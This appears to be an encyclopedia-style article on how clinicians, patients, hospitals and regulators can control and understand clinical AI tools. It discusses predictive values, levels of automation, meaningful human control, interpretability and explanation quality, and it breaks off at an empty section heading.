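# Human control and understanding of AI systems in healthcare

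## Clinical AI tools and the two requirements

Hospitals and doctors use artificial intelligence (AI) to estimate patients' risks, read scans, and search and summarise medical research. Much of this software is clinical decision support, which gives clinicians patient-specific information or advice, such as a risk score, an alert or a suggested diagnosis. Human-centred AI is a design approach that judges an AI system by how well it serves and strengthens the people who use it or are affected by it. Its advocates set two requirements for a clinical tool: people should be able to control what it does and understand its output.

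Clinical AI tools are now common. The American Medical Association (AMA), a professional body of US doctors, surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026. Its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) reports that 72% use at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The AMA's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), gives the figure as 81%, but that includes another 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. Physicians mostly use AI for reading and paperwork. 39% use it to summarise research and standards of care, and 30% to draft discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes. Only 17% use it to help with diagnosis.

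### Three kinds of tool

A risk score built into the health record runs automatically. It uses data that staff have already entered, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, to estimate the chance of some event. If the estimate passes a threshold, an alert appears on the clinician's screen. Epic, a US vendor of health record software, sells such a score for sepsis. The scoping review *Framing the Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Concepts and Methods* (2025) describes a prototype by Soliman and colleagues that predicts which heart failure patients will be readmitted to hospital. ASTP (2025), the health technology office of the US health department, reported that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, most often to predict inpatients' risks or the course of their illness. Of these hospitals, 80% took models from their record software vendor, according to Becker's Hospital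 Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?*, and about half had built some of their own.

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories. *Interpretability of Clinical Decision Support Systems Based on Artificial Intelligence* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2023) cites one by Kermany and colleagues that screens for treatable blinding diseases. The program takes a scan from optical coherence tomography, which uses light to image the layers of the retina, and returns a diagnosis with the relevant regions of the scan highlighted.

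Language models, the newest of these tools, are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce more text, and clinicians can ask them questions in ordinary English. With OpenEvidence, for example, a doctor types a clinical question and receives a written answer that draws on medical journals. *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026) reports the company's own estimate that 40% of US doctors use the tool daily. That figure is best treated as an upper estimate, because it is hard to reconcile with the AMA's survey, in which 39% of physicians used any AI tool for research summaries, daily or not.

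### How often an alert is right

Discussions of whether such tools work often use four measures, which a hypothetical example can define. Suppose a hospital installs an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. The hospital then admits 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have sepsis.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
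| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag, here 855 out of 950, or 90%. The clinician on the ward sees alerts, not these rates, and only 40 of the 135 alerts are right, even though both rates look respectable. This share, about 30%, is the positive predictive value.

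The positive predictive value depends on how common the condition is, which sensitivity and specificity do not show. Write *p* for the share of patients who have the condition. Then

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

With *p* at 5%, this gives 0.04 / 0.135, the same 30%. In a ward where only 10 patients in 1,000 have sepsis, the same software produces 8 true alerts and 99 false ones, so about 7% of its alerts are correct.

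The fourth measure, the area under the curve, describes the score behind the alert. The hospital can lower the alert threshold to catch more sepsis, but this also causes more false alarms. Raising it has the opposite effect. Plotting sensitivity against the false alarm rate (1 − specificity) at every possible threshold gives a curve, and the area under it runs from 0.5 for a score no better than chance to 1 for a perfect one. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, counting ties as half. If the invented tool produced only "alert" or "no alert", its area would be (0.80 + 0.90) / 2, or 0.85. Vendors and researchers often report this figure first, but a tool can have an area of 0.85 even when seven in ten of its alerts are false, as in this example.

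The right to override an AI tool gives doctors little control unless they can tell its true alerts from its false ones. A doctor who dismissed all 135 alerts would be right 95 times but would also dismiss alerts for 40 patients with sepsis.

### Where human-centred AI came from

Human-centred AI grew out of AI and human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design computers that people can use. The two fields had little contact for decades, which Grudin (2009), in *AI and HCI*, attributes largely to their different aims. AI researchers, many of them trained as mathematicians, wanted to build a rival to human intelligence. They worked on expensive machines, with government funding that didn't depend on quick results. Researchers in human-computer interaction drew on psychology and tried to improve products that ordinary people were about to use, so they tested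 designs on people early and often. The fields also competed for funds and students, so human-computer interaction did well in the "AI winters", when enthusiasm for AI collapsed. In Grudin's account, cheap computing brought the fields together because AI techniques could now run on the machines that everyone had.

Both requirements were already under discussion in the 1990s, when some designers were promoting software "agents" that would guess what a user wanted and act on the guess. Shneiderman objected in *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces* that surprising changes leave people anxious and unable to restore what they had, and that the promoters of agents usually avoided the question of who is responsible for failures. Shneiderman proposed instead an interface in which users see the objects they are working on, act on them directly, and can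 reverse what they did. The evidence was mostly historical, such as pilots who switched off their automatic piloting devices. Shneiderman's standard for "comprehensible" was much lower than that of many later writers on medical AI. A driver understands what turning the ignition key does without knowing the algorithms in the engine computer, and Shneiderman thought software should hide its complexity in the same way.

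The term "human-centred AI" caught on around 2018, when Stanford University founded an institute for it. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (Xu, 2026) describes an approach that aims to amplify human abilities and avoid harming or replacing people. It also lists several frameworks from the years after 2018, including Shneiderman's argument that a system can combine high automation with high human control. *Understanding Human-Centred AI* (Schmager, Pappas and Vassilakopoulou, 2025), a literature review, groups the properties that a human-centred system should have under oversight, comprehension and integrity. The first two are roughly the same as control and understanding.

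It is less clear how far the approach has changed actual products. *Framing the Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Concepts and Methods* screened more than a thousand records and found 14 studies that met its criteria, about half of them conference abstracts. Four of the studies named explainability as a design principle, and one named decision-making authority. The paper concludes that current principles are often vague and difficult to implement.

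### Who has to control and understand what

Control, or controllability, is the degree to which people can direct, correct, override or stop a system in time to affect the outcome. Understandability is the degree to which a given person can grasp how a system works, or why it gave an output, well enough for the task at hand. Neither definition specifies who these people are, and both requirements mean different things for different people.

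In the sepsis example, the doctor or nurse has a minute or two to decide whether the alert justifies giving this patient antibiotics. Some indication of why the score is high helps, as does the freedom to disagree with it. For the patient, who may never learn that a score existed, control means being able to refuse treatment or have a decision reviewed, and understanding means getting an explanation in everyday language. The hospital committee that buys the tool never meets the patient, but it can choose the threshold, restrict the alert to certain wards or switch it off. To do this sensibly, it needs test results from patients like the hospital's own. A regulator decides whether the vendor may sell the tool and what the vendor must disclose, and needs evidence of how the tool performs across many hospitals.

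Official statements tend not to distinguish between the people who might control clinical AI tools or need to understand them. In 2021, the World Health Organization issued six principles for AI in health. *WHO guidance on Artificial Intelligence to improve healthcare, mitigate risks worldwide* (UN News, 2021) reported that the first is to protect human autonomy, because people must remain in control of health systems and medical decisions. Another is to ensure "transparency, explainability and intelligibility", in the wording of ITU (2022), the United Nations telecommunications agency. Neither principle specifies who should have control or who should be able to understand the AI.

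In practice, committees hold much of the control. TechTarget's *Hospital adoption of EHR integrated predictive AI spikes* reports that in 2024 two-thirds of hospitals named a specific committee or task force among those responsible for evaluating predictive AI, while 82% had checked models for accuracy and 74% for bias. But ASTP found that fewer did such checks for all or most of their models. Doctors want a larger part in these decisions. In the AMA survey, 55% wanted to be consulted about adopting AI in their practice and a further 30% wanted to be responsible for it.

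### MYCIN, and what neural networks took away

People have demanded that medical programs explain themselves for about fifty years. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed at Stanford in the 1970s, advised physicians on which bacteria were causing a severe infection and which drugs to give. It used if-then rules that its developers obtained from experts. One rule was roughly this: if the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and round, then there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*. The 0.8 was a "certainty factor", a measure of how strongly to believe the conclusion if the conditions definitely held.

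*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces part of a consultation. When the program reached its fifteenth question, whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, the user typed WHY. The program displayed its current goal, finding the organism's category, and the rule it was using. It had already established that the organism was gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. Under the rule, if the infection had also begun outside hospital, there was strongly suggestive evidence for a particular family of bacteria. Typing WHY again displayed the next higher goal, identifying the organism, and the rule that needed the category. Typing HOW beside any listed fact showed where it came from. For the oxygen result, the program displayed the rule it had used, and for the staining result, it reminded the user that they had supplied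 the answer at question 11.

During a consultation, MYCIN built a "history tree" that recorded every goal, the rules it had tried for that goal, and whether each rule had succeeded or failed. The WHY command moved up the tree and the HOW command moved down it. The programmers had written the rules from only 60 basic elements, each with an English template, so MYCIN could turn a rule into a sentence mechanically. The physician therefore read a translation of the same rule the program was running, and the program never had to compose an explanation.

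MYCIN's explanation facility began as a debugging aid. Its purpose widened after 1973, when G. Anthony Gorry, who worked on a kidney disease program at MIT, argued that experts must be able to see the steps and facts behind a conclusion so that they could correct them. *The Structure of the MYCIN System* shows the same link between understanding and control in the design. Alongside the consultation and explanation programs, MYCIN had a third program that experts used to update its rules. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* describes a later survey by the MYCIN team, in which 200 physicians ranked good explanations as the most important requirement for a computer consultant. The survey recorded what doctors said they wanted, but it is weak evidence that explanations would improve their decisions. The team also acknowledged that MYCIN could show which rule it had used but not the medical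 reason why the rule held, which made it a poor teacher.

Rules also had a practical drawback, because people had to collect them from experts, write them down and keep them up to date. Neural networks avoid that work. A neural network is a large set of simple calculating units joined by numerical weights. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the network's outputs come close to the right answers. Nobody writes a rule about gram-negative rods, and whatever the network has learned about them is spread across its weights, which may number in the millions. No single weight corresponds to a statement that a doctor could check.

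A neural network therefore has nothing for the WHY command to print. An engineer can list every multiplication that led to a given output, but the list is useless to a clinician. Xu and colleagues class neural networks as black boxes, models whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose calculation they cannot follow. Some models that learn from data, such as small decision trees, are readable. In their review, Xu and colleagues hold that black boxes tend to do better on large and complex data, which is the usual reason for accepting them. A doctor can ask a language model "why?" and get a fluent paragraph back, but the model generates that paragraph in the same way as its first answer, with no history tree to read it from.

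## What it means for a person to control a clinical AI system

A doctor who can dismiss a sepsis alert has a different kind of control over the software than the committee that chose the alert threshold. Early research on automation mostly focused on the simpler question of how much of the job the machine does. Researchers usually assumed that more automation meant less human control.

### Ten levels of automation

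In 1978, the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation, from a person working unaided to a computer acting alone. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) gives the list in its widely cited form. The table below applies it to an imaginary program that helps doctors choose antibiotics.

| Level | What the program does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the doctor chooses and prescribes |
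| 2 | Lists every suitable drug |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one drug |
| 5 | Recommends one drug and orders it if the doctor agrees |
| 6 | Orders the drug unless the doctor objects within, say, ten minutes |
| 7 | Orders the drug, then always notifies the doctor |
| 8 | Orders the drug and notifies the doctor only on request |
| 9 | Orders the drug and notifies the doctor only if its own rules call for it |
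| 10 | Orders the drug with no reference to the doctor |

The biggest change comes between levels 5 and 6. If a busy doctor does nothing, the patient gets no drug at level 5 but gets whatever the program selected at level 6. From level 7 up, the doctor can't prevent the order, and the levels differ mainly in what the doctor finds out about it.

A single level of automation cannot fully describe a system that automates some tasks and leaves others to people. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A sepsis alert automates the first two almost completely and leaves treatment to the staff, so it has no obvious place on a ten-point scale of automation. Sheridan remarked in the same year that people had taken the published levels of automation more seriously than expected.

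Shneiderman objects that both the levels and the stages imply that full automation is the goal and that people give up control as automation increases. Shneiderman admits to having repeated this idea in textbooks.

### Control and automation as separate dimensions

Shneiderman's alternative puts human control on one axis and automation on the other, so a design can be high on both. A phone camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure and corrects for shaking hands, but the user still previews the picture, decides when to take it, and can touch the screen to change the focus. Surgical robots are a medical example, with automation that lets a surgeon cut more precisely in hard-to-reach organs.

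Airbags, pacemakers and implanted defibrillators have to act before anybody could step in, so they combine high automation with low human control. Shneiderman wants these devices to be designed and tested very carefully, and monitored throughout their use. Playing the piano combines low automation with high human control, since people do it for the sake of doing it themselves.

Shneiderman also warns against both excessive automation and excessive human control. The designers of the Boeing 737 MAX's automatic flight control system believed it could not fail. The manual didn't mention the system, and pilots weren't trained to override it. Excessive human control lets people make deadly mistakes that a simple guard would have prevented. One such guard keeps a jet's reverse thrusters from engaging until a sensor in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground. Xu calls the two dangers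 over-automation and over-control.

### Four designs for a pain pump

Shneiderman illustrates the framework with a pump that relieves pain in patients who have had surgery, have severe cancer or are in a hospice.

The simplest design is a morphine drip that delivers a fixed amount at regular intervals. It has little automation, and the patient can't control the dose. A more automated pump would set the doses using the time of day, the patient's activity and readings from body sensors. The patient still couldn't control the dose, and the sensors can't measure how much pain the patient feels.

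The third design is patient-controlled analgesia, which hospitals already use. The patient squeezes a trigger to get more of the drug. Because a patient could take a fatal overdose, the trigger stops working for a lockout period after each dose, typically 6 to 10 minutes, and the pump also caps the total dose over one to four hours.

The pump needs a lockout to keep doses from coming too close together, and a cap to keep many properly spaced doses from adding up to a dangerous amount. Suppose, for illustration, that each squeeze delivers 1 mg of morphine and the lockout is 6 minutes. A patient who squeezes at every opportunity gets 10 mg an hour, or 40 mg in four hours. If the cap is 20 mg in four hours, the pump stops responding after about two hours.

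Shneiderman favours the fourth design. The patient still squeezes a trigger, but the pump uses sensors and machine learning to set a suitable dose for that patient and illness. It can also explain to the patient how it works and why it limits the drug. Staff in a hospital control centre monitor hundreds of pumps, deal with failures and review the records.

The lockout deliberately takes a power away from the patient, and the pump is better for it, which is a good argument against treating control as something to maximise. The fourth design is harder to judge because the patient loses some control over the dose while the control centre's staff gain some control over the pump. Shneiderman puts it in the high-control half of the chart along with the third, but whether human control has gone up or down overall depends on whose control counts and for how much. Shneiderman has no way of measuring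 this, and lists objective measures of control as a subject for future research.

Sadeghian and Hassenzahl (2023), in *On Autonomy and Meaning in Human-Automation Interaction*, doubt that the two axes are independent. They see an inherent conflict between giving control to a person and building a machine that largely controls itself. In their view, the framework mostly leaves people to monitor the automation and step in when it fails, which people do badly because they get bored, tired and distracted and lose the skills they would need to take over. They argue that better explanations would not solve this, because a full explanation given while the system is running would overload the person. The result would be "pseudo-accountability", in which people answer for things they could not really follow.

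The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Book Review* (2022), a friendly account of Shneiderman's later book, gives their criticism some support. It describes the goal as the most automation that still allows the highest level of human supervision. On that reading, the need for supervision limits automation, so the trade-off remains. But the objection is much stronger against some forms of control than others. A nurse watching a screen for rare errors will miss some, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it, makes this more likely. A dose cap that a doctor set earlier still works when nobody is paying attention.

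### Controllability as a property of the machine

Engineers have a narrower definition that leaves open who is watching the system. *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC TS 8200, 2024), a technical specification from two international standards bodies, defines controllability as the property that lets a controller intervene in how an AI system functions. The system must show its current state well enough for the controller to act, and it must accept and carry out the controller's instructions, so that its state changes.

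A pain pump meets the first condition if it displays the doses it has given and the time left in the lockout. It meets the second if pressing "stop" halts the drug. The specification calls the places where a controller can act "control points", and on the pump these would include the trigger and the nurse's keypad. If the pump can no longer receive or execute workable instructions, perhaps because its network connection has failed, it is in an "out of control state", even if it is delivering the right dose.

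The controller need not be human, so a separate program that shuts off the pump at the dose cap would count, even with nobody in the room. The specification treats controllability as a technical prerequisite for human oversight, and the definition can't provide much more than that. For example, a stop button is a control point even if the nurse reaches it too late to help the patient.

The specification also recommends controllability for systems that nobody can fully explain. Control therefore partly substitutes for understanding, but a controller still needs to know enough about the system's state to tell when to intervene.

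### Five powers

People can have five separate powers over a clinical system: setting its goal, approving its actions, overriding them, stopping the system, and changing it afterwards.

Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, argue that people must set a system's central aims rather than let them emerge from the algorithm. For the sepsis alert, the hospital committee does part of this when it chooses a threshold. The vendor did another part when it decided which patients in the training data counted as having sepsis. The doctor on the ward usually has no part in either decision.

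A system that needs approval does nothing until somebody agrees, whereas a system that people can only override goes ahead unless somebody objects. Liu and Xu add that a correction has to take effect. If a physician changes a diagnosis but the software then restores its own, the physician has no real authority.

Stopping a system affects all of its outputs, not just one as overriding does. A hospital can switch off a sepsis alert and go back to its old methods, but a patient who switches off an insulin pump needs another source of insulin fairly soon. The power to stop a system is therefore only useful if the system can enter what ISO/IEC calls a safe state, which doesn't lead to unwanted consequences.

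If people can't change a system after it makes a mistake, they have to keep correcting that mistake. A doctor may dismiss the same false alert every night, but only the vendor or the hospital can adjust the model or its threshold. They need records to do so, which is one reason Shneiderman wants detailed audit trails.

The ten levels cover who chooses and who acts, but not who set the goal or who can change the system later. Clinicians and patients also ask for different things. In a table from *Cancer care at the time of the fourth industrial revolution*, health professionals said they would feel in control if a tool made suggestions and they made the final decision. They also listed accuracy, proven validity and reproducible results, which are reasons to rely on a tool rather than ways to direct it. One participant in *Cautious optimism*, a study of public views on medical AI, wanted to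 be able to opt in or out at any time. Another worried about systems deciding without a human overseer, but added that this was surely the point of having them.

### Meaningful human control: tracking and tracing

A person can hold several of these powers and still have little control. For example, a soldier who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on decides almost nothing. This is why debates about autonomous weapons produced the term "meaningful human control". *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out two necessary conditions for such control.

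Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe phobia of going outside may fail to help an injured person in the street, despite seeing every reason to, because their decision process doesn't respond to those reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the process by which people act, and adapt both requirements to it.

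Under the condition called tracking, a system must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The test, borrowed from the philosopher Robert Nozick, is whether the system would have responded differently if the facts had been different. For example, a program trained to tell wolves from huskies was instead detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It gave correct answers, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A program that diagnosed pneumonia by recognising the scanner used for the sickest patients would fail the test for the same reason.

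Tracking has to be reliable enough for its purpose, but not perfect. The hypothetical sepsis alert misses 10 patients in 50, and we can't determine from the definition whether that is reliable enough.

The system must also respond to what people have reason to want. Suppose a dying patient would rather put up with some pain than be too drowsy to talk to visitors. A pump that measures everything correctly but always maximizes pain relief fails this patient unless somebody can change its goal.

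Tracing requires at least one person, among those who design or use the system, who can understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. A hospital could easily end up in the same position if a vendor's engineers know that a score works badly after surgery but assume doctors will check it, while the doctors accept responsibility for their patients but trust the score too much.

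Neither condition requires a person to be present when the system acts, because control can come from decisions people made well beforehand. Similarly, a drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of a crash, but is still responsible because of the earlier choice to drink. Meeting both conditions doesn't guarantee a good result, because a system can do exactly what someone with bad aims wants.

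The account does not specify whose reasons are relevant, and this is a bigger gap in medicine than in war. Patients with the same illness want different things, and their wishes can conflict with a doctor's advice or a hospital's budget. Hille, Hummel and Braun (2023), in *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, reviewed 42 health-related documents that used the term "meaningful human control" and concluded that no robust version of the concept yet existed for health. Only 8 of them mentioned tracking or tracing. When the documents named someone in control, it was usually a clinician and seldom a patient.

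Hille and colleagues propose dividing the work into enabling, exercising and evaluating control. For decision support such as a sepsis alert, the vendor and regulators could enable control through testing and certification. A doctor would exercise it by examining what led to the alert and overriding it where necessary, and the hospital committee could evaluate it by checking whether doctors had the time and information to do so. They also warn that "meaningful human control" can become a label that people use to justify a system without asking whether they should use it at all. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* treats the concept more favourably and argues that hospitals need meaningful human control in addition to the EU AI Act, whose Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

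### Four hard cases

Four cases test these definitions. Three are real kinds of device: an implanted defibrillator, an insulin pump that adjusts its own doses, and a program that screens for eye disease without a doctor. The fourth is a hypothetical radiologist who can override an AI tool but has only a few seconds for each image.

| Power | Defibrillator | Insulin pump | Eye screening | Hurried radiologist |
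|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the goal | Cardiologist, through the heart rates that trigger treatment | Patient and clinic, within the maker's limits | Maker, subject to the regulator | Maker and hospital |
| Approve | Nobody | Patient, for many mealtime doses | Nobody | Radiologist, who signs the report |
| Override | Nobody, in the seconds available | Patient | Patient or doctor, by arranging an eye examination anyway | Radiologist, in principle |
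| Stop | Clinic staff | Patient | Clinic | Hospital |
| Change afterwards | Cardiologist and maker | Patient, clinic and maker | Maker | Maker and hospital |

An implanted defibrillator monitors the heart and gives a shock when it detects a dangerous rhythm. It cannot wait for approval, because a patient in cardiac arrest loses consciousness within seconds. A rule for when AI may act without approval should therefore consider how much time there is as well as how high the risk is. Liu and Xu propose that AI should support human decisions, not make them, whenever the risk is high, but that rule would make the defibrillator useless.

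One source in Hille and colleagues' review suggests giving up meaningful human control in some emergencies for the patient's good. An implanted defibrillator doesn't require this, because the cardiologist exercises control in advance by programming the device and can adjust it at later visits. But the device can't detect a change in the patient's wishes. If a dying patient no longer wants shocks, it will keep giving them until somebody turns that function off, so keeping the device in line with the patient's wishes depends on a conversation between the patient and the clinic.

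An automated insulin pump reads a glucose sensor every few minutes and adjusts the flow of insulin. Most of these systems still need the patient to enter meals. The patient holds most of the powers over the system and is also the person who knows about plans such as a long run that afternoon. Tracing therefore depends heavily on training. A patient who doesn't know that the sensor can give false readings may not know when to use the controls they have.

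In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which screens adults with diabetes for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. A staff member in an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes. The software then recommends either seeing an eye specialist or repeating the screening in 12 months, and no doctor has to interpret the images. The family doctor could disagree but generally lacks the training to read a retinal photograph, so the maker, which knows how the software performs, is mainly responsible for the result. The clinic still controls what happens next. Its staff need to know that the software tests for only one disease, because a patient with glaucoma could get a negative result and wrongly conclude that their eyes are healthy.

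On the ten-level scale, the radiologist appears to have the most control, because the tool only recommends and nothing happens without a signature. But a few seconds may not be enough to examine the image, compare it with the tool's answer and work out why they differ. Hille and colleagues quote a paper on surgical robots that excludes this kind of "perfunctory validation" from meaningful control. The radiologist would also get the blame for a missed tumour, despite having had little chance to find it.

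The cardiologist has more control than the radiologist, even though the cardiologist is absent when the defibrillator fires and the radiologist signs every report. A shorter list of images would help the radiologist, while more override buttons would not. The hospital decides how many images are on that list.

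## What it means to understand a clinical AI system

A radiologist might be unable to work out why an AI tool marked a shadow as a tumour, even with a whole morning to study the image. Researchers describe what is missing as transparency, interpretability or explainability, but they don't agree on what these words mean.

### Three words with unsettled meanings

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers often called models interpretable without saying what that meant, and concluded that the word covered several different ideas. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still describes interpretability as "an ill-defined concept".

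Writers also disagree about what the other terms mean. Lipton uses "transparency" to mean a person's grasp of how a model works, while others use it to mean publishing facts about a product, which may leave its workings unclear. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) calls a model interpretable only if people can also understand its purpose. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) treats interpretability as a person's ability, not a property of the model. In *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine*, Holzinger, Langs and colleagues (2019) note that many researchers use "understanding", "interpreting" and "explaining" as synonyms.

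The terms transparency, interpretability and explainability are most useful if each has one meaning. Transparency is the disclosure of facts about a system, such as its training data, intended use and measured performance. A vendor can be transparent about a model that nobody can follow. A model is interpretable if a person can follow how it calculates its output, as a physician could follow MYCIN's rules. Explainability is the extent to which people can get an account of how a system works or why it gave an output, whatever the source of that account. If the model is interpretable, they can get the account from the model itself. Otherwise they need a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model is built. Post hoc explanations can be wrong about the model, so their faithfulness also matters, meaning how closely they match what produced the output.

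Interpretability comes in degrees. Lipton's strictest test, simulatability, is whether a person could take a patient's data and the model's parameters and work through every step to the output in a reasonable time. Decomposability requires only that each input, parameter and calculation make sense on its own. Lipton also considers the training procedure, and asks, for instance, whether anyone can prove that it will settle on a single solution.

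Lipton argues that no type of model is interpretable in itself, because a very deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a small neural network. The parts of a model can also mislead even when they are easy to read. In a model that predicts flu, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk, depending on whether the model includes age and immune deficiency. If it leaves them out, and frail people are more likely both to be vaccinated and to catch flu, the vaccine will look harmful.

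### One output or the whole model

Understanding why a tool flagged one patient is different from understanding how it treats patients in general. A decision tree that asks ten yes-or-no questions in a row has up to 1,024 endpoints. A nurse could follow one patient's ten answers in a minute, but nobody could keep all the routes in mind. Conversely, a doctor may know that a score depends mostly on two blood tests but not know why it flagged a patient whose results were normal on both.

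*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) suggests that understanding a model's individual outputs and understanding the model as a whole may be different types of understanding, which draw on different mental abilities. If so, an experiment showing that explanations of single alerts help doctors would be weak evidence that those doctors understand the model.

People can also understand what a system does without knowing how it does it, like Shneiderman's driver with the ignition key. Holzinger and colleagues call this functional understanding, as opposed to algorithmic understanding of the inner workings. (*A Comprehensive Taxonomy* uses the same term for knowing what a system is for.) Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026) emphasize functional understanding in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*. They cite an experiment by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin in which post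 hoc explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change when its input changed. Hatherley and colleagues argue that a doctor who can do this has some causal understanding of the system and can better judge how far to rely on it.

This is plausible, but the doctor's predictions may only hold for the kinds of patient they have already seen. Someone who had watched the wolf detector sort a hundred ordinary photographs would probably have predicted its answers well until it misclassified a husky in the snow. Knowing that the program relied on snow would have let them predict that error. But knowing the mechanism doesn't guarantee good predictions either. An engineer who has all of a neural network's weights may be unable to predict its output for the next patient without running it.

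### Secret, unfamiliar or too complex

In 2016, the researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in algorithms. The owner may conceal the algorithm, the people looking at it may lack the expertise to read it, or it may be too complex for anyone to follow. The first kind, called proprietary opacity, would end if the owner released the information.

Hatherley and colleagues also use a distinction that Anders Søgaard drew for neural networks. A model has inference opacity if experts who inspect it can't say why, in general, a given input leads to its output. It has training opacity if they can't say how the training data produced the model's parameters. Hatherley and colleagues attribute inference opacity to size, because a large model has far more parameters than a person can hold in short-term memory. They attribute training opacity to how sensitive the training process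 is, since even reordering the examples can produce a different model.

Two hypothetical sepsis tools illustrate why it matters what makes a system opaque. One is a ten-line score that its vendor keeps secret. Each line adds points for one finding, such as 3 for high lactate (a substance that can build up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen), 2 for a heart rate above 110 and 1 for age over 65. It raises an alert at 6 points. The other tool is a neural network with a million weights, all of which its developer has published online.

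| | Secret ten-line score | Published neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment | Yes | No |
| Lack of expertise | Hardly: most clinicians could add up the points | Yes, but experts can't follow it either |
| Inference opacity | No | Yes |
| Training opacity | No, if the points came from a standard statistical method | Yes |
| Remedy | Publish the ten lines | Use a simpler model, or approximate this one with a post hoc explanation |

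If the vendor published the ten lines, any nurse could work out the score with a pencil. The developer has already published the network's million weights, but reading them at one per second without a break would take more than eleven days and teach the reader nothing useful about sepsis. Publishing the training data as well would let engineers repeat the training and perhaps get the same weights, but they still couldn't say why those weights flag one patient and not another.

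A simpler model would help with the network but not with the secret score, which is already simple. Some post hoc explanation methods need only a model's inputs and outputs, so if outsiders could run the secret score on thousands of made-up patients, they could probably reconstruct most of the ten lines. But this would only work around the secrecy, and the vendor could block it by refusing them access.

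Training helps when staff lack expertise, as they would if the vendor published its score as a regression equation that nurses didn't know how to read. Training can't reveal a secret score or make a million weights easier to follow, so a hospital that responds to either of these tools with a course on AI is addressing the wrong problem.

### Measuring what an explanation achieves

Even an accurate explanation may not help the doctor who reads it. Jia, McDermid and Hughes (2023) argue in *The need for the human-centred explanation for ML-based clinical decision support systems* that many explanations reflect machine learning researchers' idea of a good explanation rather than what clinicians want.

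Holzinger and colleagues describe explainability as a system's ability to highlight the parts of the data or model that contributed to an output. They introduced the term "causability", modelled on usability, for the extent to which an explanation gives an expert a specified level of causal understanding with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specified setting. A heat map on a scan might therefore have high causability for a radiologist and very little for a family doctor.

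Causal understanding is a demanding standard, because most models learn correlations. Suppose a sepsis model assigns a higher risk to patients whose doctors have ordered blood cultures, which test for bacteria in the blood. An explanation that cited the order would be faithful to the model, but the order reflects a doctor's existing suspicion of infection and doesn't cause the illness. Holzinger and colleagues accept that most algorithms have no causal model behind them, so somebody has to connect what the algorithm uses with causes a doctor would recognise.

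Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2020), in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, turned the idea into a questionnaire, the System Causability Scale. Users rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), such as "I could change the level of detail on demand". The score is the sum of the ratings divided by 50. As an illustration, a doctor at the Ottawa Hospital rated the Framingham Risk Tool, which estimates a person's ten-year risk of coronary artery disease from seven facts, including age, smoking and cholesterol. The ratings added up to 43, giving a score of 0.86.

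That score is less impressive than it looks, because a user who strongly disagreed with every statement would still score 0.2, and one who was neutral throughout would score 0.6. Holzinger and colleagues also acknowledge that the gaps between neighbouring ratings may not be equal, which makes adding up the ratings questionable.

A more serious problem is that the questionnaire records how well people think they have understood. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019) warns that people can feel they have understood something when they haven't. The questionnaire may work better as a way to start a conversation. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* describes giving an adapted version to experts after each round of work with a software agent and using their answers to ask more detailed questions.

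### Understanding as a set of abilities

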